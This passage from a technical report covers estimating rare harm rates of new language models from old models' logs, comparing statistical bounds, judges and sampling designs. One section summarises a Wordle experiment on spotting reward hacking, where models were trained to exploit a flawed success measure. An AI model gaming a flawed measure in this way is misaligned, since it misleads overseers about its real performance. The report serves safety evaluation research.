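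The guaranteed limit improves less, from 0.0053 to 0.0028. The empirical Bernstein range term depends on the largest M for any prompt, so it stays at 0.001 however few prompts are risky. Analysing the risky prompts as a separate log would not reduce this term. That log would have only 4,000 records, so its range term would be 50 times as large, and multiplying by the 2% share of prompts would bring it back to 0.001.

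The assumption fails if the new model causes severe harm on a prompt with a limit of 0. The bound leaves out the 0.0006 of uncovered mass on those prompts, so it would not account for a model that had started to hide security flaws in ordinary code. A harmful record on one of these prompts would disprove the limit, but a log with no such records is evidence only about the old model.

An evaluator might give doubtful prompts a limit of 0.1 instead of 0 or 1. This assumes that at most 10% of their unexplored outputs are harmful, which a single harmful record could not disprove. In a conversation with several turns, only the user's opening message can safely determine the limit, because later messages depend on the model's replies.

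### Assuming that harm varies smoothly

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, consider a system that observes some features of a case and then chooses an action. They assume Lipschitz continuity, which means that for any one action, the expected outcomes of two cases differ by at most L times the distance between the cases' features. The evaluator chooses L, and a smaller L is a stronger assumption.

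Importance weights estimate the part of the outcome that comes from actions the old system could take. For actions with a logging probability of exactly zero, Khan and colleagues find upper and lower limits with two linear programs, which are optimisation problems with only linear formulas. Applied to harm, the program for the upper limit is:

1. Give each case in the log an unknown harm rate t between 0 and 1 for the action in question.
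2. If the old system could take the action in that case, fix t at the value that a model fitted to the log predicts.
3. Require any two values of t to differ by at most L times the distance between their cases.
4. Choose the remaining values to make the average of t over the unsupported cases as large as possible, weighting each case by the new system's probability of the action.

The lower limit comes from making the same average as small as possible. Solving such a program numerically could take on the order of n⁵ operations, but Khan and colleagues prove that a short formula gives the same answer in about n². The upper limit for an unsupported case is the smallest value of

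fitted harm rate + L × distance

over all the supported cases, or 1 if every value exceeds 1. Other unsupported cases never tighten this limit. By the triangle inequality, a path to a supported case through another unsupported case is never shorter than the direct path.

Their first experiment used a yeast classification dataset with eight features per case. The action was to guess one of four classes, and the outcome was 1 for a correct guess. The logging policy never guessed a class that a fitted classifier gave a probability below 0.05. With 10,000 samples and L = 3, the interval contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 97% of trials. With L = 1 it never did, because the fitted model violated the smoothness assumption and there was no valid interval.

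The second experiment used one hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009, with clicks as the outcome. The logging policy withheld certain articles from users who seemed unlikely to click, and the target policies withheld them from fewer users. With L = 1, the intervals were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than intervals without a smoothness assumption. The fitted model's predictions alone overestimated the click rate. For larger values of L, the intervals consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from data in which Yahoo chose articles at random.

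Neither experiment tested rare outcomes. Khan and colleagues removed six rare classes from the yeast data so that every class would appear in their samples. The tolerance of 0.01 is 56 times the harm rate in the example log. The intervals also do not account for sampling error. With 1,000 yeast samples, even the intervals without a smoothness assumption contained the true value only 75% of the time. Khan and colleagues note that standard methods for adding a sampling margin do not seem to apply to the smoothness bounds.

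#### Smoothness between texts

The method needs a change before it can handle language models, because it compares different cases that received the same action, and two prompts hardly ever receive the same long answer. The evaluator would have to assume instead that harm varies smoothly across pairs of prompts and outputs. The distance between pairs could be measured with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The evaluator would also need a sample of the new model's outputs, because there is no other practical way to identify unexplored texts.

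Suppose a typical unexplored output in the example is 0.2 away from the nearest explored record, whose fitted harm rate is 0.0001. With L = 1, the output's harm rate is at most about 0.2, and the unexplored-region bound falls from 0.001 to 0.0002. With L = 5, the harm rate could be as high as 1, so the bound stays at 0.001. If the distance were 0.1 and the evaluator kept L = 1, the bound would be 0.0001, which is below the actual unexplored harm of 0.00015. The evaluator could not detect this error from the log.

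We have good reason to doubt that severe harm is smooth in this sense. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that two texts that differ only by a negation can be close in semantic space and still lead to entirely different results. Changing one digit can turn a safe dose into a lethal one, and correcting one line can make broken attack code work.

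If a judge always gives the same text the same label, one close pair of records with different labels is enough to make the method useless. For example, if a harmful record and a harmless record are 0.05 apart, L must be at least 20. When L is 20, the formula gives a limit of 1 for any unexplored output more than 0.05 away from every explored record.

Khan and colleagues suggest fitting a model, preferably a smooth one, and finding a minimum for L from how steeply it changes between supported cases. They warn that outcomes may change much faster where there are no data. The minimum is also likely to be far too low when harm is rare, because a smooth model fitted to four harmful records among 200,000 will predict a rate near zero almost everywhere. Harm will then seem to change slowly between cases only because there are so few examples of it.

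More records help little when each text has many coordinates. The smallest mean squared error that any method can guarantee for these bounds shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of records and d is the number of coordinates. With 200,000 records, this factor is about 0.03 for d = 5 and 0.98 for d = 1,000.

The method is more useful for finding how much smoothness a decision requires, which Khan and colleagues recommend over committing to one value of L. In the Yahoo data, for instance, they could guarantee a click rate of at least 4.5% for one policy if L was at most 0.5. For the unexplored-region bound in the example to be no higher than 0.0003, L would have to be at most 1.5 at a typical distance of 0.2. An evaluator who needs that bound could then look for pairs of similar texts that break this condition.

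Khan and colleagues also consider the assumption that outcomes rise with a risk score. Applied to harm, this would mean that each unexplored output is no more harmful than any explored output with a higher score. However, the most worrying outputs may score higher than anything in the log, and the upper bound on their harm would still be 1.

### Predicting harm with a model

An evaluator who accepts more assumptions can predict the harm of unexplored outputs directly. The prediction g could come from a model trained on the log or from an automatic judge. The *doubly robust* estimator adds a weighted correction for the prediction errors found in the log:

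estimate = average of g over the new model's outputs + (1/n) × sum of w × (h − g) over the log

The name refers to two conditions, either of which makes the estimate right on average. If g is correct everywhere, the correction has an expected value of zero. If the weights are correct and the log has full support, the correction removes the average error in g.

If both models would have received the same prompts, g can also depend on the prompt alone, and the first average then requires no new outputs. Bottou and colleagues use such predictions mainly to compare two possible changes to a system, because much of the ordinary variation between searches affects both equally.

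Neither form of robustness protects the estimate in the unexplored region if g is wrong there. Tamano notes that without support, the bias depends on the prediction error for the unsupported actions. The same holds above a cap. If weights of R or more count as zero, the correction never reaches those outputs, and the expected estimate is:

explored harm + uncovered mass × average prediction for the unexplored outputs

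In the example, the same log can give different estimates, depending on the harm rate a model predicts for unexplored outputs. If the model predicts 0.0001, the same rate as class B, the estimate stays at 0.000028. If it predicts their true average of 0.15, the estimate is the correct 0.000178, and if it predicts 0.5, the estimate is 0.000528.

A *switching* estimator uses weighted labels below the cap and predictions above it. It has the same expected value as the doubly robust estimator with zeroed weights, because the predictions for explored outputs cancel on average. The doubly robust estimator has less sampling error if g identifies the harmful explored outputs well.

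When harm is rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000 adds 0.001 to the first average, more than five times the true harm rate. For explored outputs, the correction removes this excess on average, but the false alarms in the log still give the estimate a standard error of about 0.00007.

#### Reweighting by meaning

*OTROPE* replaces importance weights with weights based on meaning, so it does not need either model's output probabilities. The evaluator supplies graded outputs from the old model and ungraded outputs from the new one. The method then works as follows:

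1. Convert every pair of prompt and output into an embedding.
2. Choose non-negative weights for the old outputs, adding up to 1, that make the weighted old outputs resemble the new ones as closely as possible. The measure is the total distance that the weight would have to travel to turn one collection into the other, which is known as optimal transport.
3. Average an automatic judge's scores over the new outputs.
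4. Add the weighted average of the judge's errors on the old outputs.

The theory assumes that the old outputs cover the same area of embedding space as the new ones, and that the judge's errors vary smoothly there. Assuming smooth errors is weaker than assuming smooth harm, since a good judge may recognise the effect of a negation. But if the judge misses a new kind of harm, and no old output resembles it, the method has no errors to learn from. The weights also always add up to 1, so, as with self-normalised weights, their sum does not reveal lost support.

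In the main tests, the researchers estimated how often people prefer one model's answers to those of a pool of rivals. For Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, they used 1,600 graded comparisons involving Koala-13B as the log. From these they estimated win rates for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose true rates were 0.755 and 0.607. With one way of combining several small judges, the average errors were 0.049 and 0.010, compared with 0.088 and 0.065 for the doubly robust estimator. The researchers had no output probabilities and estimated the importance weights with a classifier, so this comparison does not test exact weights.

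Both the judge and the correction were necessary. In a test on RewardBench 2, another set of human preferences, the average error was 0.256 with the judges alone, 0.258 with reweighted human labels alone and 0.071 with both.

Optimal transport still failed when the old and new outputs barely overlapped. In the most extreme simulation, its average error was 6.2 for a true value of about 11.4. It recovered only about half of the true value, but this was better than the importance-weighted estimate, which was close to zero.

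None of these experiments concerned rare harm. The lowest true win rate was 0.607, and the smallest average error in any of the real-data tests was 0.006, which is over 30 times the example's harm rate. Replacing the neural embedding with counts of words and word pairs gave similar accuracy on Chatbot Arena, which suggests that these win rates depend little on the small differences that can separate a harmful text from a harmless one.

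#### Simulating an agent's environment

An AI agent takes a series of actions, such as clicking links or running code, and each result affects what it does next. Liu and colleagues estimate a new agent's performance by training a *world model*, a simulator of the environment, on an old agent's records. The simulator is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in stages until a plausible result remains. Each simulated run has four steps:

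1. The new agent receives a simulated observation, such as a web page, in a numerical form that it can process.
2. It chooses an action.
3. The simulator generates the next observation as a whole rather than word by word, and predicts the reward for that step.
4. The cycle repeats until the simulator predicts that the task has ended.

The estimate is the average total reward over many runs. The method also steers the simulated observations towards situations in which the new agent would be likely to take the later actions in the run. Liu and colleagues claim that, with a perfect simulator and full-strength steering, the steering formula gives the new agent's true distribution of runs. Their proof drops the old agent's probabilities from one step, so the claim does not hold in general. For example, if the old agent takes a harmful action 1% of the time and the new one takes it half the time,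 the formula for a single step gives 1% instead of 50%. The simulation draws its actions from the new agent, which limits the error, but the steering is not guaranteed to give the exact distribution.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on question answering, science tasks, household tasks and online shopping. They made each new agent worse in stages by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones, and checked whether the simulator ranked the resulting versions correctly. The simulator's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, averaged 0.82 over six comparisons, while importance sampling's averaged −0.61.

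Five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions, so the results are very uncertain. In one household comparison, the correlation was 0.67 with a 95% interval from −0.91 to 1. The tests measured task success rather than harm. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a correct ranking does not show that the estimated values are accurate. In the shopping test, the standard errors of the real success rates reached 4.5 percentage points, about 250 times the example's harm rate.

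A simulator trained on an old agent's records is least reliable for actions the agent never took. If no logged agent ever deleted a company's database, the simulator has no example of what happens afterward.

### Grading fresh outputs from the unexplored region

Generating new outputs removes the need to guess how harmful the unexplored region is. The evaluator can still use the old grades for everything else:

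1. Run the new model on prompts drawn from the same distribution as the log's, and record its probability for each output.
2. Run the old model over each new text, under the sampling settings used for the log, to calculate the text's weight.
3. Grade only the outputs with weights of R or more, including those that the old model could not have produced.
4. Divide the number of harmful outputs found by the total number of fresh outputs, graded or not. This is an unbiased estimate of the unexplored harm.

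In the example, with a cap of 20, about 100 of the 100,000 fresh outputs need grading. About 15 of these are harmful, 5 from class C and 10 from class D, so the estimated unexplored harm is 15 / 100,000, or 0.00015. The exact 95% interval for a Poisson count of 15 runs from 8.4 to 24.7, which gives an interval of roughly 0.00008 to 0.00025 for the unexplored harm.

Scoring the fresh outputs is useful even if nobody grades them. The share with weights of R or more estimates the uncovered mass with a standard error of about 0.0001, compared with 0.00075 from the much larger log. In a fresh sample, the evaluator counts the unexplored outputs instead of inferring their share from the average weight. If none of 100,000 fresh outputs is unexplored, the 95% upper limit on the uncovered mass is 0.00003 by the 3/n rule.

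Fresh outputs also resolve the earlier case of successful safety training, in which half of the new model's answers to one kind of request were the same short refusal. Among 10,000 fresh answers, about 5,000 would be that refusal, which graders would need to read only once.

A lower cap often makes sense when fresh grades are available. In the example, no outputs have weights between 3 and 20, so lowering the cap from 20 to 3 adds no grading. With the betting method and the typical log of four harmful records, the lower cap reduces the 97.5% upper limit on explored harm from 0.0004 to 0.0001. The evaluator can look for gaps like this in the weights of a small pilot batch of fresh outputs, then set the cap before using the rest. A cap below 2 would also put class B in the unexplored region and raise the number of outputs to grade from about 100 to about 20,000.

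The method requires access to both models. If the developer has retired the old model, or offers it only through a service that doesn't report probabilities, nobody can calculate the weights of new texts. The new model must also be safe to run. A chat model can generate text privately without harming anyone, but an agent with access to real accounts or servers can do damage during the test.

The evaluator can include kinds of prompts that the log lacks, if they can obtain realistic examples. The log contains no information about answers to these prompts, so all of the answers count as unexplored and need grading. The other methods for narrowing the bound cannot measure harm on prompts missing from the log.

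If grading is quick, direct counting is simpler, because the evaluator can grade every fresh output and ignore the log. Among 100,000 outputs, about 18 would be harmful, giving a 95% interval of about 0.00011 to 0.00028 for the whole harm rate. Using the log helps when grading is slow. If an expert needs five minutes per output, grading all 100,000 takes more than 8,000 hours, while grading only the 100 unexplored ones takes about 8.

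### A model report for the example

A report on a logged harm estimate should show how much of the final limit comes from each source of uncertainty. The table shows three versions for the typical log of 200,000 records, with two harmful records in class A, two in class B and an average clipped weight of 0.999. The fresh-output version uses the expected counts of 100 unexplored outputs, 15 of them harmful.

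| | Log alone | With limits by prompt | With 100,000 fresh outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, fixed before grading | 20, with zeroing | 20, with zeroing | 20, with zeroing |
| Explored harm | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| Sampling interval for explored harm | 0 to 0.0004 | 0 to 0.0004 | 0 to 0.0004 |
| Uncovered mass | 0.0010 | 0.0010, including 0.0004 on risky prompts | 0.0010 |
| Unexplored-region bound, before sampling error | 0.0010 | 0.0004 | Replaced by measured harm of 0.00015 |
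| The same, with its sampling margin | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 0.00025 |
| Upper limit on the harm rate | 0.0029 | 0.0010 | 0.00065 |
| Harmful records at or above the cap | None | None | None in the log; 15 in the fresh sample |
| Additional assumption | None | Severe harm is impossible on 98% of prompts | None |

The intervals for explored harm use the betting method because the normal approximation is unreliable with four harmful records. The log-only limit is therefore 0.0029 here, rather than the 0.0025 given by the normal approximation. The first two columns still use the normal approximation for the uncovered mass, so their final limits are not fully guaranteed. Each final limit combines two one-sided 97.5% limits, so its nominal confidence level is 95%.

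All three versions also assume that the records are independent, the labels are correct, the recorded probabilities are exact, and the new model's users will send the same kinds of prompts. A report should state these assumptions beside the final limit, because none of the margins in the table accounts for the possibility that they are wrong.

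## Whether language-model logs meet the conditions

An upper limit from logged data is useful only if most of the new model's outputs have small weights, and valid only if the recorded probabilities and labels are correct. The example log meets both conditions by design, since 99.9% of the new model's outputs have weights of 2 or less and every label is correct. Logs of long text from real models meet these conditions much less well.

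### Small differences multiply over long text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is the product of each token's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. If the new model makes each of 500 tokens just 1% more likely than the old model does, the output's weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145.

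The usual measure of the gap between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the natural logarithm of the weight, averaged over the target policy's outputs, in nats. The divergence adds up across tokens, so an average of 0.01 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that a reweighted average needs roughly e^L records, where L is the total divergence. For 5 nats this is about 150, so roughly 150 old records do the work of one fresh output. The result comes with conditions:

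- The log must have full support. Otherwise L is infinite.
- The logarithm of the weight must usually be close to L. If it typically varies by s, the required number lies somewhere between about e^(L−s) and e^(L+s).
- The theorem limits the absolute error, which says little about a harm rate that is itself tiny.
- Some quantities need fewer than e^L records. The proof that this many are necessary uses the hardest case, which is the average weight. That is also the quantity from which an evaluator calculates the uncovered mass.

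The second condition matters even at 500 tokens. Suppose the tokens' ratios are independent and all close to 1. The logarithm of the weight is then roughly normally distributed, and its variance must be 2L because the weights average 1 under the logging policy. For L = 5 the standard deviation is about 3.2, so the required number could range from 6 to 3,500 within one standard deviation.

The table applies the same idealised model to outputs of different lengths, at 0.01 nats per token, with weights of 20 or more set to zero.

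| Tokens | Total divergence (nats) | e^L | Uncovered mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 5 | 150 | 0.74 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 500 million | 0.996 |

Even at 50 tokens, the uncovered mass is about 35 times the example's harm rate. At 500 tokens, the uncovered mass would be as low as the example's 0.001 only if the two models differed by no more than about 0.0007 nats per token.

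*Causal Judge Evaluation* reports a similar pattern in a simulation that used sequences of 25 to 400 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000, exact weights, and three sizes of difference between the policies. For the two larger differences, the share of logged sequences typical of the target policy fell from over 80% at 25 tokens to under 1% at 400. The error of the weighted estimate grew from about 0.02 to 0.5, while the error from fresh sequences stayed near 0.01. With the smallest difference, the share stayed above 70% for sequences longer than 100 tokens.

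### When the outcome is rare

Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove a version for rare events, in which only the harmful outputs matter. Let r be the harm rate, and let H be the average logarithm of the weight over the target policy's harmful outputs. The required number of records is then roughly:

e^H / r

Direct counting needs on the order of 1/r outputs, so reweighting needs e^H times as many. The figure of 150 therefore applies to rare harm only if the harmful outputs themselves average 5 nats. H can be negative after successful safety training, and far above 5 if the new model has learned a harmful skill.

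For the reachable harm in the example, H is about 2.7, and the formula gives a required log size of about 190,000 records. The log has 200,000, yet 82% of such logs contain no harmful class C record. The formula's estimate is too low here because class C's weight is well above the typical value that H represents.

*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) replaces this approximation with an exact condition. The number of records must be large compared with w/r for nearly every harmful output that the target policy produces. For class C, w/r is 50 / 0.000078, or about 640,000, so an accurate estimate would require several times that many records. The condition describes what happens as harm becomes ever rarer, so it gives only an order of magnitude for a single log.

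Beh and colleagues also compare reweighting with direct counting. If the old model produces the harm far less often than the new one does, direct counting gives an accurate estimate at some sample sizes where reweighting does not. In the example, 17,000 fresh outputs from the new model contain about three harmful ones on average, while 17,000 logged outputs from the old model contain 0.3.

### Sampling settings that remove outputs

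A language model normally gives every token some probability, so in principle it could write any text. Developers often restrict which tokens it can choose. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. *Top-p* sampling keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their combined probability to reach p. Both methods then scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

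If five possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01, top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps the first three and removes the other two. Any output with a removed token at this point has a logging probability of zero, even if the rest of its text is ordinary. A safety-trained model may give the first token of a harmful answer a probability of only 1%, so these settings can remove the outputs that the evaluator is looking for. Top-k sampling with k = 1 leaves one possible output per prompt, as in Angell and colleagues' single-answer test of Llama-3.1-8B, which found far less harm than repeated sampling did.

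The share of outputs that the log cannot contain also grows with output length. Suppose the old and new systems use the same model, but only the old one used top-p sampling. If the tokens removed by top-p have a total probability of 1% at every step, a 500-token output from the new system avoids them all with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The other 99.3% of the new system's outputs could never appear in the log. If the removed tokens have a total probability of only 0.1% at each step, that share is still 39%.

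An evaluator can detect this loss only by using the probabilities that applied during sampling. In the 1% case, the correct weight of every record is 0.007, so one minus the average weight gives an uncovered mass of 0.993. If the evaluator instead uses the model's probabilities from before the software removed any tokens, every weight is 1 and the uncovered mass appears to be zero.

### A test on real chat prompts

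In its main experiment, *Causal Judge Evaluation* tested reweighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers compared it with four other policies: a clone with the same settings and a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version designed to give unhelpful answers. GPT-5 scored the quality of every answer. The estimators received all the scores from a cheaper judge and between 5% and 100% of GPT-5's scores.

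Ordinary self-normalised weights ordered 38% of policy pairs correctly by average quality, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Making the weights depend on the judge's score instead of the exact text, to stabilise them, raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the records to over 80% for the three policies that differed from the logging policy. However, the share of correctly ordered pairs rose only to 47%. Scoring fresh outputs with a calibrated judge ordered 94% of pairs correctly, and combining those outputs with reweighted records did not improve on this.

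| Target policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, steadied | Logged outputs typical of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26% | 99% | 80% |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82% | 19% |
| Unhelpful version | 0.4% | 85% | 26% |

An effective sample size of 82% to 95% means that the steadied weights typically differ from 1 by only 20% to 50%, so the estimate for any new policy tends to be close to the old policy's average. This probably explains why steadying the weights cut the typical error from 0.16 to 0.025, close to the error from fresh outputs, without improving the ranking. The error figures leave out the unhelpful version, and the remaining policies were similar in quality. For harm, an estimate close to the old model's rate can be badly wrong, as it would be in the example.

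The researchers attribute the poor rankings partly to coverage, which is shown in the last column. They call an output typical of the target policy if its average probability per token is within the range of the most probable 90% of the target's own outputs. They recommend relying on logged data only if at least 70% of the logged outputs are typical.

This threshold is too weak for rare harm. The definition excludes a tenth of the target policy's outputs, while classes C and D together make up only a thousandth. It also checks whether the old model's outputs are typical of the new model's outputs, rather than whether the old model could have produced the new ones, so a log with one bland answer to every prompt could score 100%.

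The experiment measured average quality, which depends on every answer, so it does not measure the error for rare harm. Its smallest reported errors are more than 100 times the example's harm rate. The experiment is still strong evidence against reweighting long chat answers after a substantial change of model. The researchers expect reweighting to remain workable for short outputs, nearly identical models and choices between tools.

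### A precision floor that can disappear

*Causal Judge Evaluation* also derives a lower limit on the standard error of any estimate based on weighted outcomes:

standard error ≥ σ × α / √(βn) × √(1 + χ²)

For any set of outputs, α is the set's probability under the target policy and β is its probability under the logging policy. χ² measures how differently the two policies distribute their outputs within the set. σ² is the smallest variance of the label for any fixed prompt and output in the set.

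If a judge always gives the same text the same label, σ is zero and so is the limit, however poor the coverage is. The limit is also zero if the judge is inconsistent on some texts but always gives the same label to some ordinary harmless answer in the chosen set, because σ² is the minimum label variance over that set. For most harm labels, the formula therefore cannot show that reweighting is imprecise.

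The proof divides the variance into label noise and differences between outputs, then drops the second part. For rare harm, the second part contains nearly all of the sampling error. Keeping it and choosing the harmful outputs as the set gives a limit that doesn't disappear. Let r be the reachable harm rate under the target policy, and s the logging policy's harm rate:

1. The logging policy's average of w²h is at least r²/s, with equality when all harmful outputs have the same weight.
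2. The variance of one weighted label is therefore at least r²/s − r².
3. Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error. As a fraction of r, it is at least √((1/s − 1)/n), or about 1/√(ns).

The quantity ns is the expected number of harmful records. In the example log it is four, so the standard error of the unclipped estimate must be at least 50% of the reachable harm rate. The actual standard error is about 140% of that rate, because the weights of the harmful outputs vary widely. Reducing it to 10% would require at least 100 expected harmful records, and so a log of at least 5 million records.

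### Exact weights in a word game

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a small experiment that avoids both long text and uncertain probabilities. The researcher trained versions of a model with half a billion parameters to play Wordle. The model could choose from only 156 words, so the researcher could calculate every weight exactly.

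The researcher tested whether logs could reveal reward hacking, in which a model scores higher on a flawed measure of success while getting worse at the real task. Seven attempts to produce such a model with reinforcement learning failed, so the researcher trained models to imitate a script that exploited the flawed measure. The strongest of these solved 64.5% of its games, up from 53%, but it took more guesses, and its score on a measure that also rewarded speed fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

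For a harmlessly retrained model that stayed close to the logging policy, the estimate from the log was 0.397, and the values from actual play were about 0.385 to 0.401. The estimate appears to be of the flawed measure, on which the logging policy averaged 0.396. If so, an unweighted average of the log would have been about as accurate, which makes this result weak evidence for reweighting.

For every reward-hacking model tested, the effective sample size rounded to 0.00 as a share of the records. Harmless models also had poor coverage, with the best reaching only 0.03, so poor coverage did not identify hacking. None of six diagnostics distinguished hacking from harmless changes that made the weights equally variable.

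The models did differ in how often they chose words to which the logging policy gave only its minimum probability. The share was at most 5% for the harmless models, 12% for a model that was simply bad at the game, and 15% to 16% for the hacking models. The researcher regards this as a possible pattern and not as a detector, since a harmless model with unusual preferences might also choose such words often.

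The study used one small model and one random seed, and one apparent case of reward hacking did not replicate. Its results still illustrate that importance weights can collapse even in a short game with exact probabilities, so removing the errors in a log's probabilities would not by itself make every new model measurable.

### Errors in the recorded probabilities

The clone in the Chatbot Arena experiment directly checks the probabilities. It was the same model with the same settings, so every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100%, but the raw figure was 26%. The researchers had recomputed the probabilities by running the models over finished text through a commercial service. They suspect the gap came from differences in how the software split text into tokens, variation between runs of the service, and rounding errors that accumulated over many tokens.

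If the errors in the log weights were normally distributed, an effective sample size of 26% would correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats, so a typical weight would be wrong by a factor of about three. Independent errors of 5% in each token's ratio would be enough to cause this over 500 tokens.

The uncovered mass is much more sensitive to systematic errors. To measure an uncovered mass of 0.001, the evaluator has to know the average weight to within 0.1%. If every token's ratio were too high by only 0.0002%, the weight of a 500-token output would be too high by 0.1%, which would reduce the estimated uncovered mass from 0.001 to about zero.

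An evaluator can look for such errors if the developer saved the old model's probabilities when generating the outputs. The evaluator recomputes those probabilities and divides them by the saved ones, which should give a weight of 1 for every record. A wide spread in the weights indicates random errors, and an average other than 1 indicates a systematic error. Passing this test does not establish that the new model's probabilities are accurate.

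Some records may have no usable probabilities. *Causal Judge Evaluation* discarded 39 of 5,000 prompts for this reason. Losing 0.8% of the prompts hardly affects an average quality score, but that fraction is 44 times the example's harm rate. If probabilities are more often unusable for unusual outputs, the discarded records could contain a large share of the harm. The paper also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not let customers compute the probability of existing text for their chat models, so an outside evaluator could not have calculated the weights.

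### When users choose the model

Many services let users choose a model, or choose one for them based on the task. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) explains why this biases comparisons between logs. A reader who likes concise prose may select a model known for it and also rate its summaries more highly. A programmer may choose a coding assistant based on how difficult the project is, and the difficulty also affects whether the code works.

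The same selection can distort harm rates. Suppose 1% of a service's requests seek help with something seriously harmful. Of these, 80% go to a new model with a reputation for technical skill, while all other requests divide evenly between the new model and the old one. Harmful requests then make up about 0.4% of the old model's log and 1.6% of the new model's. If both models behave identically, giving severely harmful answers to 5% of harmful requests and to no others, their harm rates are about 0.02% and 0.08%.

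Reweighting the old log gives 0.0002 here, which is correct for the old model's prompts but only a quarter of the rate among the new model's own users. As with absent prompts, the weights do not reveal the difference.

Selection causes a further error if the harm label depends on something outside the recorded text. Two users may send the same question and receive the same answer, but only one of them intends to misuse it. If the label records whether an attack followed, it depends on intentions that may also have influenced the choice of model. A label based only on the prompt and the answer avoids this error but does not correct for the difference in prompts.

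Jin and Syrgkanis prove that a small randomised experiment can remove the bias when combined with replayed outputs:

1. Assign users to models at random and record the outcomes.
2. Use these records to estimate the expected outcome for any given prompt and output.
3. Run each model again on prompts from the same population.
4. Average the expected outcomes over the replayed outputs.

This result does not require the ordinary log, although using it can reduce the estimation error. The proof assumes that replaying reproduces the deployed model's behaviour and that the experiment covers the kinds of output that replaying generates. The outcome must mean the same thing in both settings. Hidden facts about users must influence the outputs only through the recorded prompt, which rules out conversations where a user's later messages respond to earlier answers.

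The second step is the main difficulty when harm is rare. An experiment with 10,000 outputs at the example's harm rate would contain about two harmful ones, far too few to learn which prompts and outputs lead to harm. If the label depends only on the text, judging the replayed texts directly avoids this step.

### Judge errors at low harm rates

The rarer the harm, the more a judge's false alarms outnumber the real cases. Suppose 0.01% of outputs are severely harmful, and a judge flags all of them and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Among 100,000 outputs, it flags 10 harmful outputs and about 100 harmless ones. The apparent harm rate is 0.11%, eleven times the true rate, and 91% of the flags are wrong.

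In the example log, the same judge would flag about 200 harmless records in addition to the four harmful ones. The expected weighted estimate would rise from 0.000078 to about 0.0011.

The standard correction comes from medical screening, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags. For the 100,000 outputs, the sensitivity is 1 and the formula gives the correct 0.01%. For a weighted estimate, the evaluator replaces the flagged rate with the weighted average of the flags and multiplies the false-positive rate in the numerator by the average weight.

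The correction removes the bias, but the false alarms still add noise. With about 110 flags in 100,000 outputs, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.01%, as large as the true rate. The corrected rate is negative in roughly one sample in six.

The false-positive rate is also uncertain in practice. If experts check 10,000 harmless outputs, they will find about 10 false alarms, and the estimated rate will have a standard error of 0.03 percentage points. Reducing that error to a fifth of the true harm rate would take 2.5 million checked outputs. An evaluator who could obtain that many expert grades could count harmful outputs directly.

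The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the new model's outputs as on the outputs used to measure them. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.12% on the new model, the formula would give a harm rate of 0.03% when the true rate was 0.01%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* found such a change in quality scores. A judge calibrated on the logging policy overrated the unhelpful policy by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its calibration held for the other three policies.

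The researchers also compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with a calibration method that uses the judge's full score instead of a yes-or-no flag. On 9,999 pairs of answers with human preferences, the typical error was 0.061 for the correction and 0.004 for the full-score method. But when they changed the share of positive cases in the calibration data from about half to 30% or 70%, the full-score method was off by 0.14, while the correction's bias stayed below 0.007. Evaluators of rare harm often change this share by adding extra harmful examples to their calibration data. If the true rate of harm were 0.01%, even a bias of 0.007 would be 70 times that rate.

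Having experts recheck every flagged output is more practical than correcting the total. For the 100,000 outputs, 110 checks would remove all the false alarms. The remaining uncertainty comes from harmful outputs the judge missed. To show with 95% confidence that less than 0.001% of unflagged outputs are harmful, a tenth of the true harm rate here, experts would have to check about 300,000 unflagged outputs and find none harmful.

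## Collecting records that reach rare harms

Evaluators who have not yet collected their records can choose the logging policy instead of accepting the output probabilities of the model that produced an existing log. A policy that makes harmful outputs common in the log and keeps their weights small can cut the amount of grading by a factor of ten or more. However, a poorly chosen policy can miss much of the harm and still give a very small sampling error.

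### The ideal logging policy

Sampling error comes from variation in the weighted labels, so the best logging policy makes all of them equal. For harm labels, such a policy exists:

1. Give every harmless output a probability of zero, since the plain estimator stays unbiased without them.
2. Give each harmful output a probability of q(y) = p(y) × h(y) / r, where r is the target policy's harm rate. Dividing by r makes the probabilities add up to 1.
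3. Every output that can appear then has the weight p(y) / q(y) = r.
4. Every record is harmful and has a weighted label of r, so the estimate is exactly r for a log of any size.

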